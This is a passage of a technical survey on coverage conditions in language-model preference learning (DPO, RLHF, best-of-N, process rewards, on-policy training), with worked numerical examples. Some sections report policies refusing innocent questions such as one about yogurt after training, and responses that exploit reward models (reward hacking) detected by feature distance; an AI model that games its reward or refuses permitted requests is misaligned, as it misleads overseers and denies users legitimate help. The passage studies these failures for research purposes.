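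or zero if that is negative. The numerator is the error in the policy's advantage over the reference model, and the denominator is the typical error on a pair in the data. For linear rewards with unrestricted weights, and v equal to the reference model's average features, K equals K_lin.

The algorithm picks the policy with the best worst-case result, and the derivation of DPO+SFT starts from the same principle. The number of pairs it needs grows with K². When π = π_ref, the coefficient is zero, so the theorem guarantees a policy at least as good as the reference model.

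A short calculation relates K to the density ratio w = π/π_ref. Subtracting the mean ḡ of the error under π_ref gives

E_π[g] − E_ref[g] = E_ref[(w − 1)(g − ḡ)] ≤ √(C − 1) × √(E_ref[(g − ḡ)²]),

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The mean squared difference between two independent outputs' errors is twice the variance, so

K ≤ √((C − 1)/2) ≤ √C∞.

Zhan and colleagues state the outer bound, √C∞, and say that K reaches it when G contains every function. But K reaches only the middle value when both outputs are drawn from π_ref. For the tilt in the original three-output example, the middle value is 1.8 and √C∞ is 8.1.

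The relative condition number has a weaker guarantee, because it concerns squared errors. Replacing w by its maximum shows that κ ≤ C∞, with equality when every output has its own feature. The average coefficient C is not enough here. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, use the squared version for general reward classes, requiring

E_π*[(g − ḡ)²] ≤ κ E_data[(g − ḡ)²],

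where π* is their target policy. They prove that DPO, IPO and related methods approach this target under the condition, which seems to conflict with the claim that DPO needs all-policy coverage. But they also assume a limit on the log probability of every response under every policy in the class. A response with probability 10^(−470) would require a limit of at least 1,082, and for DPO's logistic loss their bound gets worse as the limit grows.

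### Raising the probability of an unseen output

Song and colleagues give an example in which a policy learns to favour an output that the data never contain. The reference model gives each of three outputs a probability of one third, and every comparison is between the first two. The paper prints the reward weights as (10, 1), which would make y₁ the best output, but its conclusion requires (1, 10), so those weights are used here. The last column gives the exact tilt for β = 5.

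| Output | Features | Reward | In the data? | Reference probability | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | Yes | 33.3% | 10.5% |
| y₂ | (1/2, 1/2) | 5.5 | Yes | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| y₃ | (0, 1) | 10 | No | 33.3% | 63.6% |

Raters prefer y₂ to y₁ about 99% of the time, so with enough comparisons the learner can estimate the reward gap as 4.5. Moving from y₁ to y₂ changes the features by (−1/2, 1/2), and so does moving from y₂ to y₃. Under a linear reward, y₃ must be better than y₂ by another 4.5. The learner then has all three rewards up to a constant, which is enough to compute the tilt. DPO reaches the same policy if its policies have the form π(y) ∝ exp(w·φ(y)), because its implicit reward is then linear too.

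The density ratio of y₃ relative to the data is infinite, but its feature coverage is good. With v = φ(y₂), a policy that always gives y₃ has K_lin = 1, so any error in the measured gap carries over to the unmeasured gap without amplification. Song and colleagues use a different measure, E_π[φᵀΣ⁻¹φ], where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. If y₁ and y₂ are equally common in the data, this measure is 2 for a policy that always gives y₁ or always gives y₂, and 10 for one that always gives y₃, so it is at most 10 for any policy.

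Tilting lowers the probability of y₂, although raters nearly always prefer it to the only alternative they see. This happens at every value of β because y₂'s reward is exactly halfway between the other two. In Huang and colleagues' four-output problem, every response in the data also becomes less likely, but there the cause is a harmful error. A fall in the probability of preferred responses therefore does not by itself indicate failure.

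Song and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with 100 outputs and 16 features. They trained on 10,000 comparisons among 50 outputs that did not include the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the best output more likely and the preferred outputs in the data less likely.

### What changes without shared features

Suppose instead that each output has its own independent reward. The comparisons then give no information about y₃, since the data would be the same if its true reward were −10. A DPO policy that fits the comparisons can give y₃ any probability below 1, as in the earlier counterexample.

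In a second simulation, Song and colleagues gave 500 outputs independent random rewards and collected comparisons among half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, which shows that it can move probability to unseen outputs without any evidence about their quality. This does not prove that the policy became worse, because the unseen outputs were no worse on average than the seen ones.

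### Realisability as the price

Feature coverage works only if the reward class contains the true reward, an assumption called realisability. Zhu et al. and Zhan et al. both make this assumption. Agarwal et al. make a similar one about the policy class and relax it to approximate realisability in an appendix.

If the features in the table stay the same but the true reward of y₃ is −10, the true reward is no longer linear in the features. A linear reward still fits every comparison perfectly and still predicts 10 for y₃. Tuning with β = 5 then lowers the expected true reward from −1.2 to −4.8. K_lin does not reflect this error; it is still 1 because it depends only on the features and the data.

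Adding a feature that equals 1 for y₃ and 0 for the other outputs would restore realisability, because the class would then contain the true reward whatever the reward of y₃. But no comparison in the data involves the new feature, so K_lin becomes infinite for a policy that always gives y₃. In general, enlarging the class makes realisability easier to satisfy, but it can raise K, up to the density-ratio limit, and never lowers it.

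Even when the reference model covers every output equally, DPO can fail without realisability. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, consider three outputs with rewards 1, 2 and 0 and a uniform reference model. The policy has a single parameter t and gives the outputs probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1, so raising t makes the first output more likely and the second less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third outputs, DPO raises t to fit the difference in their rewards. At β = 5, this lowers the probability of the best output from 33% to 27% and the expected reward from 1 to 0.94, and more data of the same kind would not help.

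Gopalan and colleagues describe this as failure under perfect coverage, but the preference data rarely contain the best output. If the pairs came from the uniform reference model, DPO would favour the best output and the expected reward would rise to about 1.03. The expected reward falls only if raters compare the first and third outputs more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. Their broader point still holds, because DPO with a realisable class would recover the correct rewards from either dataset. The example also shows a disadvantage of merging the reward model with the policy, since a separate reward model could represent all three rewards even if the policy had only one parameter.

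### Neural networks

The linear theory treats the features as fixed. Zhu and colleagues say they do this only to simplify the analysis, and note that OpenAI kept training the features while learning the reward for InstructGPT. If the features change, the relevant coefficient is K for the class of all reward functions the network could learn. Computing it would require searching over all the network's weights and knowing the true reward. Developers could freeze the features and train only the last layer, but the true reward would then have to be a weighted sum of features that the network learned for another purpose.

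An adversary can exploit any gap between the features and the true reward. Suppose the adversary finds a nonsensical response with the same features as a good one. The two are equally well covered under every feature-based measure, and a linear reward gives them the same score. If raters would score them differently, no function of the features can equal the true reward, and more coverage would not fix this error.

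Ordinary training can exploit similar errors. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained mainly for harmlessness on HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, refused innocent questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a separate one penalised them. The problem did not arise on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and refusing is correct. The reward model seems to have learned to reward refusals without learning when they are appropriate, although the paper does not measure whether refusals of harmful and innocent questions have similar features.

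### Measurements in real reward models

The closest thing to a measurement of feature coverage comes from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They measure how far a response's features s lie from those of the model before reinforcement learning, using the Mahalanobis distance

√((s − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (s − m)),

where m and S are the mean and covariance of the earlier model's features. The average squared distance under a policy is Song and colleagues' coverage measure with the mean subtracted from the features.

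Miao and colleagues tested four language models on 15 datasets, using GPT-4 to label responses that exploited the reward model. These responses had much larger distances in the reward model's features than normal ones, as feature coverage would predict. However, this held only for a reward model trained to discard information that does not help predict preferences. In a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably indicate reward hacking, so distance in its features is a poor guide to reward error.

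With the special reward model, a penalty on the distance acts as an error bar that carries over between similar responses, unlike count-based error bars. GPT-4 compared Llama 2 models trained with and without the penalty. On harmlessness prompts, the penalised model won 39% of comparisons and lost 16%. On helpfulness prompts, where reward hacking was less common, it won 28% and lost 24%. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses reward-model activations to compute Mahalanobis distances from training examples to an evaluation set, but only as a baseline.

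Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that answers close to the training data in feature space can still receive unreliable rewards. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β and scored its answers to mathematics problems with three reward models. At higher β, the answers were closer to the reward models' training data, but the reward models disagreed more. The evidence is weak because, with only three settings, a perfect rank correlation in a given direction arises by chance one time in six, and the average disagreement rose only from 1.80 to 2.09. They also measured closeness by cosine distance from the centre of the training data, which ignores how the features vary. Miao and colleagues found that cosine distance failed to separate hacked responses from normal ones even in their special reward model.

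## Response length and the coverage profile

Features shared between responses can make coverage better than the density ratio suggests. Length tends to work in the opposite direction. A language model writes one token at a time, so the density ratio of a response with H tokens is a product of H token ratios:

π(y)/π_ref(y) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | y₁, ..., yₜ₋₁)/π_ref(yₜ | y₁, ..., yₜ₋₁).

Small differences at each token therefore multiply. If the token ratios are independent and identically distributed under the reference model, the average coverage coefficient is

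C = (1 + χ²)^H,

where χ² is the divergence for a single token. Chen and colleagues give this formula in their survey of trajectory ratios.

Suppose that at every step the reference model picks one of two tokens with equal probability, while the policy picks the first one 55% of the time. The χ²-divergence is then 0.01 per token.

| Tokens | KL (nats) | Average coefficient C | Largest ratio C∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
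| 100 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 14,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 21,000 | 2 × 10^41 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 2 × 10^43 | 10^414 |

The KL grows in proportion to length, and the two coefficients grow exponentially with it. The response consisting only of the favoured token has the largest ratio. At 1,000 tokens, the policy produces that response with probability about 10^(−260), so the response hardly affects the average.

### Why the exact tilt does not grow with length

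The exp(R/β) bound on the tilt's density ratio does not depend on length, which seems to contradict the table. The two fit together because a tilt's token ratios are not independent. Let Z(y₁, ..., yₜ) be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of the first t tokens. The tilt multiplies the probability of the next token by

Z(y₁, ..., yₜ)/Z(y₁, ..., yₜ₋₁).

Multiplying the ratios for all tokens cancels every intermediate Z and leaves exp(r(y)/β)/Z, the usual ratio for the whole response. Once the opening of a response nearly guarantees the highest reward, the remaining token ratios must be close to 1. With R = 1 and β = 0.2, no exact tilt can favour one token at 55% for a thousand steps, because the largest whole-response ratio would have to stay below 148.

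Exponential growth can still arise because training may not produce an exact tilt. A softmax model can shift every token's probability slightly, regardless of the reward, and a theorem about all such models must cover that case.

It can also arise because rewards add up over tokens. If each favoured token earns 0.04 and β = 0.2, the 55% policy is exactly the tilted policy. The reward range for 1,000 tokens is then 40, and exp(R/β) is about 10^87, so the bound holds but is too loose to limit much.

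Good answers may also be exponentially rare because of the task itself. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps and the reference model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem about once in 23,000 attempts, so a policy that always solves it has a C of about 23,000. If a correct solution earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the tilt with β = 0.2 succeeds only 0.6% of the time. Reaching 50% requires a β of about 0.1, or about 0.01 for a problem with 10,000 steps. At a fixed β, length does not affect the bound, but the β needed for a given success rate is inversely proportional to length.

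### A whole response as one action

Most of the theory so far treats a complete response as a single action. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adopt this setting explicitly in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* and argue that it captures reinforcement learning for one-shot reasoning. Treating the response as one action removes the need to model intermediate states and gives the tilt a simple formula.

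It also lets many responses count as equally good. The measure of response coverage is the average over prompts of 1/π(Y*), where Y* is the set of all responses with the highest reward. If a correct answer has a million wordings and the model gives each one a probability of 10^(−7), the model is correct 10% of the time and the measure is 10. A policy that always used one particular wording would have a density ratio of 10 million.

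The probability that best-of-N sampling fails to find an optimal response is at most the model's response coverage divided by N. Response coverage is an average over prompts, so a few hard prompts can raise it sharply. If the model succeeds only once in a million attempts on one prompt in a thousand, those prompts alone add 1,000 to the average.

Treating the response as one action hides where it goes wrong. A proof with one bad step near the end and a proof that is nonsense throughout both earn zero, and the bandit setting cannot give partial feedback. The bandit setting also leaves out tasks in which a model acts, sees a result and acts again. In such tasks, the environment's probabilities cancel from the density ratio, but the policy's probability ratios from each turn still multiply.

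### Coverage of individual states

Reinforcement learning theory often measures coverage one step at a time. A state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, and an action is the choice made there. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare two coefficients. Trajectory concentrability is the worst-case coefficient for whole sequences of states and actions. State-action concentrability, C_sa, is the largest ratio between two policies' probabilities of reaching a given state at a given step and taking a given action. Each of these probabilities sums over all the sequences that include that state and action at that step, so C_sa is never larger than trajectory concentrability.

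The trajectory coefficient can be far larger than C_sa. For example, a task might have 100 steps, two actions at each step, and a state that records only the number of steps taken. If the data come from choosing actions uniformly at random and the target policy always takes the first action, C_sa is 2, while the trajectory coefficient is 2^100, or about 10^30.

The choice of coefficient seems to affect how much feedback developers should buy. Process supervision gives a reward for each step in the data, while outcome supervision gives only the total. A reward model fitted to totals could overrate one step and underrate another so that the errors cancel in the data, but they might not cancel under the target policy. Many researchers therefore expected outcome supervision to depend on trajectory coverage.

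Jia and colleagues prove that C_sa is enough in both cases. If f is the error in the total reward and each step's error lies between −1 and 1, then up to a numerical constant

E_π[|f|] ≤ √(H³ × C_sa × E_ref[f²]).

In the 100-step example, H³C_sa is two million, which replaces a factor of 10^30.

The proof relies on the Markov property, which means that what follows a state does not depend on how the process reached it. Errors after a common state therefore cannot cancel differences in the error accumulated before it, so the total can stay small only if that earlier error is nearly constant across sequences. The target policy reaches the exceptional states at most C_sa times as often as they appear in the data, so most of its sequences also have small total errors.

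This argument helps little with ordinary language models. The next token can depend on all the earlier text, so the state is the whole text so far. The last state then identifies the entire response, and C_sa is essentially the trajectory coefficient. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they extend their theorem to DPO, and suggest robotics as a setting where many routes lead to the same state. Their DPO theorem also assumes that the absolute log ratio of every sequence is at most V/β under every policy in the class, where V is a bound on the total reward. This assumption already caps every trajectory ratio at exp(V/β).

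### Outcome rewards and process rewards

Even if outcome data contain enough information to learn a reward, step-by-step rewards may make it easier to find a good policy. A common way to get them without human labels is to complete a partial solution many times with some policy μ and record how often the completions succeed. This estimates μ's Q-function, the expected final reward after taking a given action. Subtracting the expected reward before that action gives the advantage.

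Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy μ is a valid process reward, because the advantages along a solution add up, on average, to the gain in final reward over μ. Q-functions can fail as process rewards. Suppose the first step offers a safe route, where every ending earns 0.9, and a risky route, where one ending earns 1 and the other earns 0. If μ chooses at random throughout, the Q-values add up to 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 along the safe route but only 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 along the best risky solution. A learner that maximises their sum therefore takes the safe route and earns 0.9 instead of 1. The advantages add up to 0.2 for the safe route and 0.3 for the best risky solution, which ranks the two correctly.

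*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) finds a much larger benefit from process rewards. It studies a model with fixed features, in which each prompt has exactly one correct response, made up of H tokens from a vocabulary of k. A policy gradient method samples responses and raises the probability of those that earn a reward. With outcome rewards, the number of reward queries it needs depends on how likely the base model is to produce the correct response. On prompts where the base model does no better than random guessing, that number can grow as k^H.

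A process reward that confirms each correct token changes the problem completely. The learner can try tokens one at a time, keep the first correct one and move on, which takes a number of queries proportional to Hk. For 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32, k^H is about 10^193 and Hk is 4,096. (Both figures leave out logarithms and the factor that measures how well the features separate correct tokens from incorrect ones.)

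They tested this in a synthetic task of that size, with prompts drawn from 32 clusters. For four of the cluster centres, the base model's probability of the correct response was below 10^(−12). Outcome rewards left it near zero, while process rewards raised the average. The failure of outcome rewards is unsurprising, since even if all of the roughly four million training responses had been attempts at those four prompts, the expected number of correct ones at the starting probability would have been at most about 0.000004.

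Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu contrast their result with that of Jia and colleagues. They describe the barrier as computational, not statistical, because it also applies to queries of a reward model that has already been learned. But the two results are compatible even without this distinction. When the state is the whole text and the base model is guessing, C_sa is k^H, so Jia and colleagues' bound is also exponential in H.

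The advantage of process rewards depends on their accuracy. The theorem assumes a reward that always correctly indicates whether the text so far begins the one correct response. Real proofs and programs have many correct continuations, and a developer has to learn the process reward from data. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave that problem open.

### The coverage profile

A single coefficient can hide whether poor coverage affects every response or only a few. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a whole curve instead. For a target policy π and a reference model π_ref, the coverage profile at N is

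Cov_N(π ‖ π_ref) = P_π[π(y)/π_ref(y) ≥ N].

The coverage profile at N is the probability, averaged over prompts, that the target produces a response whose density ratio is at least N. Smaller values mean better coverage.

In the original three-output example, the tilt's density ratios are 0.44, 5.4 and 65.8. Only the rare output has a ratio of at least 10, and the tilt produces it 6.6% of the time, so the profile at N = 10 is 0.066. At N = 5 the uncommon output also meets the threshold, and the profile is 0.60. For N above 65.8, the profile is zero.

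The other measures can be read from the same curve. The worst-case coefficient is the value of N at which the profile reaches zero, and the average coefficient is the area under the profile from N = 0, which is 7.4 here. The profile also gives the full distribution of the log ratio, and the KL is the mean of that distribution.

If each prompt has one correct response and the target always gives it, the profile is the share of prompts on which the reference model succeeds with probability at most 1/N. One very hard prompt in a thousand can add at most 0.001 to the profile, whereas it can dominate response coverage. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu use the inverse of the same curve. They fix a share of prompts, such as the hardest 5%, and consider the reference model's probability of success at that boundary.

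### Why best-of-N depends on the profile

Chen and colleagues prove that a good profile is sufficient for best-of-N sampling when the sampler can see the true reward and that reward lies between 0 and 1. If Cov_M is at most 1/2 and N is at least 2M log(1/ε), best-of-N falls short of the target's expected reward by at most

Cov_M + ε.

The proof uses rejection sampling again, with M in place of C∞. Discarding responses with ratios of M or more lowers the reward by at most Cov_M. The procedure still accepts each draw with probability at least 1/(2M), so the probability that it rejects all N draws is at most exp(−N/(2M)), which is no more than ε. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring draw, so it does at least as well as this procedure whenever the procedure accepts a draw.

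For the three-output tilt, M = 10 and ε = 0.01 require 93 draws and guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.076. Best-of-93 actually has a higher expected reward than the tilt, 0.54 compared with 0.33.

The profile is also necessary, but in a weaker sense. For every target and every N of at least 2, some reward function makes best-of-N fall short of the target by at least half of Cov_2N. One such function assigns 1 to responses with ratios of at least 2N and 0 to the rest. The target's expected reward is then Cov_2N. Each reference sample has reward 1 with probability at most Cov_2N/(2N), so the probability that any of N samples does is at most half of Cov_2N.

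With N = 10, this reward goes only to the rare output, so the tilt earns 0.066 and best-of-10 earns 0.010. Under the example's actual rewards, best-of-10 falls short of the tilt by less than 0.003. A poor coverage profile rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible reward, but performance on a particular task may still be good.

### Why a large KL need not mean a poor profile

A small KL guarantees a good profile, since for N greater than 1

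Cov_N ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref)/(log N − 1 + 1/N).

This follows from writing the KL as the average of w log w − w + 1 under the reference model, where w is the density ratio. This expression is never negative, and each unit of target probability with a ratio of at least N contributes at least log N − 1 + 1/N to the average. In the three-output example at N = 10, the bound is 0.61 and the actual value is 0.066. Chen and colleagues prove that the bound is nearly exact for some pairs of distributions, so no general improvement is possible.

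Choosing a sampling budget with the KL bound gives N of about exp(KL/ε) for a shortfall near ε. This N can become impractically large for long responses, since KL over a whole sequence tends to grow with length. Chen and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable even in a simple model with one parameter. For any method that learns from n sequences of length H and returns a model in the class, there is a case where the KL from the data distribution to the learned model is at least H/(4n) with a probability of at least 25%. With 1,000 sequences of 10,000 tokens, H/(4n) is 2.5 nats, and the KL bound would then require an N of about 10^109 to bring the profile down to 1%.

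The profile can nevertheless stay small, because a few badly modelled prompts may account for nearly all the KL. Suppose a model matches the data perfectly on 99% of prompts. On the other 1% there is only one correct response, and the model gives each correct token a probability of one half. For a response of H tokens, the density ratio on those prompts is 2^H. The KL grows from 0.7 nats at 100 tokens to 7 at 1,000 and 69 at 10,000, while the profile at N = 1,000 stays at 0.01.

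Chen and colleagues also give a version of the KL bound that does not grow with length in this example. It caps each response's accumulated KL at log N, because once a response is too unlikely to appear among N samples, making it even less likely does no further harm to best-of-N. With the cap, the bound on the profile at N = 1,000 is about 0.023 for any length.

When the drift affects every response, the profile gets worse with length. The policy that picks one of two tokens 55% of the time produces a response with a ratio of a million or more about 0.3% of the time at 1,000 tokens and more than 99.9% of the time at 10,000 tokens. The coverage profile distinguishes these two kinds of growth.

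### What next-token prediction learns to cover

The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* concerns how well a model trained by next-token prediction, before preference fine-tuning, covers the data distribution, which is taken as the target. In the simplest case there are two outputs, and we can suppose that one has a probability of 0.001 in the data distribution. As with the rare output in the three-output example, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 draws miss it. If they do, maximum likelihood gives it a probability of zero, which makes the KL infinite, but the profile is only 0.001 at every N. With a much larger dataset, the estimate is very likely to be at least half the true probability, in which case the profile is zero for every N above 2.

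Chen and colleagues show that the same thing happens in richer models. If a training response has a density ratio of at least N, the learned model gives it a log probability at least log N below the true one. A model with many such responses would fit the data worse than the true distribution does, so maximum likelihood would not choose it. The argument uses only the fact that the ratio is at least N, not its exact size, which keeps sequence length out of the main terms. For the model with fixed features, the bound on the profile is roughly the number of features divided by the number of sequences, and length enters only through logarithms.

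Response length can still matter. When the number of features is very large, the bound depends on how many tokens are hard to predict from the preceding text. Chen and colleagues expect only a few such "pivotal" tokens, with most of the others nearly determined, but in the worst case every token is pivotal. The theorem also assumes exact maximum likelihood. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, in one pass over the data with a fixed step size, can leave a coverage profile proportional to H/(T log N) after T sequences. Chen and colleagues prove that normalising the gradients removes the dependence on H.

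Good coverage of the data does not guarantee good coverage of the outputs that preference fine-tuning favours. If the data contain correct responses 10% of the time, a policy that produces only those responses has a density ratio of 10 relative to the data. Its profile at N is at most 10 times the data's profile at N/10, so a profile of 1% for the data can become 10% for the policy. In the two-output case, a policy that always gives the output missing from the training data has a profile of 1 at every N.

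### Experiments with paths through graphs

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on small transformers trained to find paths through layered graphs. In the first experiment, each graph had four valid paths, and the training data used one of them. The rule for choosing the path differed between two classes of graph, which made up 90% and 10% of the data. A graph's class depended on a hidden feature that the model could not learn to recognise during fine-tuning.

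The KL fell throughout fine-tuning. The coverage profile improved and then got worse, because the model learned to favour the majority class at the expense of the minority. The KL and the profile predicted best-of-N success about equally well at small N, but the profile predicted it better at larger N.

A simplified calculation explains the result. A model that cannot tell the classes apart might give each class's path a probability of one half, or a probability equal to that class's share of the data.

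| Probability of majority and minority paths | KL (nats) | Profile at N = 5 | Success in one try | Success in five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 97% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 0.10 | 82% | 94% |

The second model has less than half the KL and is much better with one attempt, but it is slightly worse with five.

The second experiment varied the number of intermediate layers between 8, 16 and 24. The model easily learned 94% of the graphs. Another 5% followed a rule it could not learn, and the number of valid paths in these graphs doubled with every two extra layers. The remaining 1% had several acceptable paths. The KL after training increased in proportion to path length, while the coverage profile stayed the same. This supports the theory, but the design made the result likely because the share of unlearnable graphs stayed at 5%. Longer paths therefore made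 failures more severe but not more common. In ordinary text, longer problems may also be harder to learn, which would worsen the profile.

In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on a similar task. During supervised training, their method skips the responses whose loss has fallen most since the start, so later updates focus on responses to which the model still assigns low probability. Standard training gave the lowest cross-entropy and the most correct answers in one attempt, but the filtered models succeeded more often when allowed eight attempts. Malladi and colleagues also report gains with 16 attempts on most mathematics and coding benchmarks, using a 7-billion-parameter model.

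Success within many attempts serves as a substitute for the coverage profile, which cannot be computed directly when the true data distribution is unknown. Chen and colleagues note that direct computation is possible when the data come from a teacher model with known probabilities. The same applies to a tuned policy and its reference model. A developer with access to both can sample responses from the tuned policy and count how often the ratio of its probability to the reference model's reaches N.

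### What the profile leaves out

Chen and colleagues' main theorem assumes realisability, meaning that the model class contains the true data distribution. Without this assumption, maximum likelihood can choose a bad model even when a good one is available. They construct a class of two models, one of which is close to the truth on every output, and show that maximum likelihood picks the other at least a quarter of the time, however much data is used. To choose between training checkpoints, they propose a tournament that compares how well the models cover each other's probable responses. This method works without realisability.

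The bounds also assume that prompts have the same distribution in pre-training and in later use. If the distribution changes, the bounds need another factor to account for it. For example, if a developer trains on school mathematics and then tunes on research problems, prompts with poor coverage may go from 1% of the total to most of it.

For reasoning tasks, requiring coverage of whole responses can be far too strict. Suppose the reference model reaches the correct answer 20% of the time with short explanations, while the target always reaches it with long explanations in a style the reference model almost never uses. The density ratio of every target response might exceed 10^50, so the profile would be 1 at any practical N, but best-of-N would still find the correct answer in a few attempts. Chen and colleagues define an answer-level profile, which sums the probabilities of all the reasoning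 that leads to the same final answer before taking the ratio. Here the ratio is 5, so the answer-level profile is zero for any N above 5.

The answer-level profile can be larger than the sequence-level profile at the same N, although they state that it never is. Suppose the target always gives the same answer, reached by one line of reasoning 40% of the time and by another 60% of the time, and the reference model gives each of these two responses a probability of 0.05. The sequence ratios are 8 and 12, but the answer's ratio is 10. At N = 10, the sequence-level profile is therefore 0.6 and the answer-level profile is 1. However, the answer-level profile at N is at most twice the sequence-level profile at N/2. The answer-level profile is the right measure only when the final answer is all that matters, because it gives full credit to a correct answer reached by bad reasoning.

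The necessity result applies to best-of-N, and Chen and colleagues say that the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning are unknown. Some coverage seems necessary when rewards are sparse. In experiments with Qwen models, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that training stalled when the base model almost never produced the rewarded behaviour, because there was hardly anything to reinforce. But good initial coverage is not sufficient. Huang and colleagues construct a problem on which a policy gradient method starts with a response coverage of at most 6, yet the probability of the best response becomes exponentially small during training even as the expected reward rises.

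## Coverage when the model generates its own training data

So far the preference data have come from a fixed source, usually the reference model. In online training, the model generates new responses as it changes, and the next update learns from them. The relevant density ratio then has the current policy in its denominator, and that policy moves towards the target. The reference model's coverage determines how much data training needs at the start, but it need not limit the final accuracy.

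Fresh responses do not always come with fresh labels. In standard RLHF, a fixed reward model scores the policy's responses, so they add no information about the true reward. They can still reduce the cost of poor coverage. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) compares learning a policy directly from n stored pairs with training it on its own outputs against a reward model learned from those pairs. Leaving out constants, the error bounds are

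C_Π log|Π|/n for stored pairs, and (log|Π| + C_R log|R|)/n for the policy's own outputs,

where |Π| and |R| are the numbers of candidate policies and reward functions, and C_Π and C_R are their coverage constants. A policy with a billion 16-bit parameters has a log|Π| of 11 billion, while a reward model that trains only a final layer of 4,096 weights has a log|R| of about 45,000. On-policy training attaches the coverage constant to the smaller number. This supports Swamy and colleagues' argument that judging a response is simpler than writing one, although the theorem assumes that training averages exactly over the policy's outputs.

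### How one update improves the next batch

The gain can be much larger with new preference labels. On-policy DPO samples pairs from the current policy, collects preferences and minimises the DPO loss on the new pairs. The loss still compares every policy with π_ref, so only the source of the data changes.

In the three-output example, about one reference pair in 500 compares the rare output with another. Estimating its reward to within about 0.2 takes roughly 130 such comparisons, or 64,000 pairs. If the estimate is 0.8 when the true reward is 1, and the other rewards are correct, the updated policy gives the rare output 2.5% of the time. One pair in 20 then includes it, and the largest ratio of the tilt's density to the sampler's falls from 66 to 2.6. Reducing the error to 0.02 takes a hundred times as many comparisons, or about 260,000 pairs from the updated policy, compared with 6.4 million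 from the reference model.

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle and prove a version of it for linear softmax policies,

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(θ·φ(y)).

Here φ(y) is a known feature vector of length at most 1. Setting θ = 0 gives the reference model, and some θ* of length at most B gives the exact tilt. Since θ* contains the reward weights divided by β, B grows as β shrinks.

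Their local coverage constant, C(D), concerns policies whose parameters lie within distance D of θ*. It is the smallest number such that, in every direction of feature space, the variance under the tilt is at most C(D) times the variance under any of those policies. This neighbourhood is centred on the target, unlike Song and colleagues' KL ball, which is centred on the reference model. The constant is 1 at D = 0 and at most e^(2D) for larger D.

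### The batch-size threshold

If D_k bounds the distance from θ* before a round of n pairs, then with high probability the distance afterwards satisfies

D_(k+1)² ≤ A × C(D_k)/n.

The factor A depends on β, the reward range, the number of features and how much they vary under the target. A smaller distance improves coverage, which makes the next batch more informative.

In the worst case, C(D) = e^(2D). With a starting distance of 5 and a batch size that makes A/n equal to 0.00018, the bound on the distance falls from 5 to 2, then to 0.10, 0.015 and 0.014. After that it stays near √(A/n), and coverage hardly matters. If all four batches had come from the reference model, the bound would be 1 instead of 0.014. With batches a tenth of the size, the bound after the first update would be 6.3, which is larger than the starting distance, so the argument would fail at that update. Each batch must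 therefore be at least of order C(B).

Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every method that learns only from reference pairs. They take a nearly uniform target and a reference model that makes some of its outputs very rare. Reaching a parameter error of s then takes on the order of C(B)/s² pairs. On-policy DPO needs a total of about

the larger of B²/s² and C(B) log(B/s),

up to logarithms. They describe this as an exponential separation in overhead, comparing C(B) log(1/s) with C(B)/s². That comparison leaves out B²/s², which dominates at high accuracy. With C(B) = 22,000, B = 5 and s = 0.01, the two totals are about 250,000 pairs online and 220 million offline. The saving is about 880-fold, and it stays there as s shrinks further, because both totals then grow as 1/s².

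The theory also helps in deciding how to divide the labelling budget. Shrinking the distance by a fixed factor takes a batch size proportional to C(D)/D². In the worst case above, this ratio is 880 at a distance of 5, 7.4 at a distance of 1 and 120 at a distance of 0.1. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest using large batches early, when coverage is poor, and late, when precision matters.

The constants are too large to use for planning. With 4,096 features, rewards of size about 1 and β = 0.2, A exceeds 10^12 even if the features vary as evenly as possible. The theorem also requires the class to contain the exact tilt and the labels to follow the true Bradley-Terry probabilities. If an AI judge supplies the labels, the policy converges to the judge's preferences.

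### Choosing comparisons before training

Kim and colleagues remove the dependence on coverage by drawing half of each batch from an optimal experimental design, a distribution computed in advance to minimise the largest uncertainty in any output's predicted reward. If every output has its own feature, the uncertainty for an output sampled with probability p is proportional to 1/p − 1, so the best design for one prompt samples all outputs equally. In the three-output example, the rare output would make up a third of the design's samples instead of a thousandth.

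Two rounds are then enough. The design's data make the first estimate accurate in every feature direction, so the resulting policy covers the target well. That policy's own samples then make the second estimate accurate on the outputs the target produces. With d features, an error of s takes about dB²/s² pairs per round, with no coverage constant. (This error weights each direction by how much the features vary under the target.)

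The design does not depend on which outputs the reference model favours, but it requires access to the features of all outputs. For a language model, that means searching an astronomical number of responses for every prompt. Kim and colleagues leave open how to avoid a separate calculation for each prompt. An output that is informative about the features may also be gibberish, for which the assumption of a linear reward is least likely to hold.

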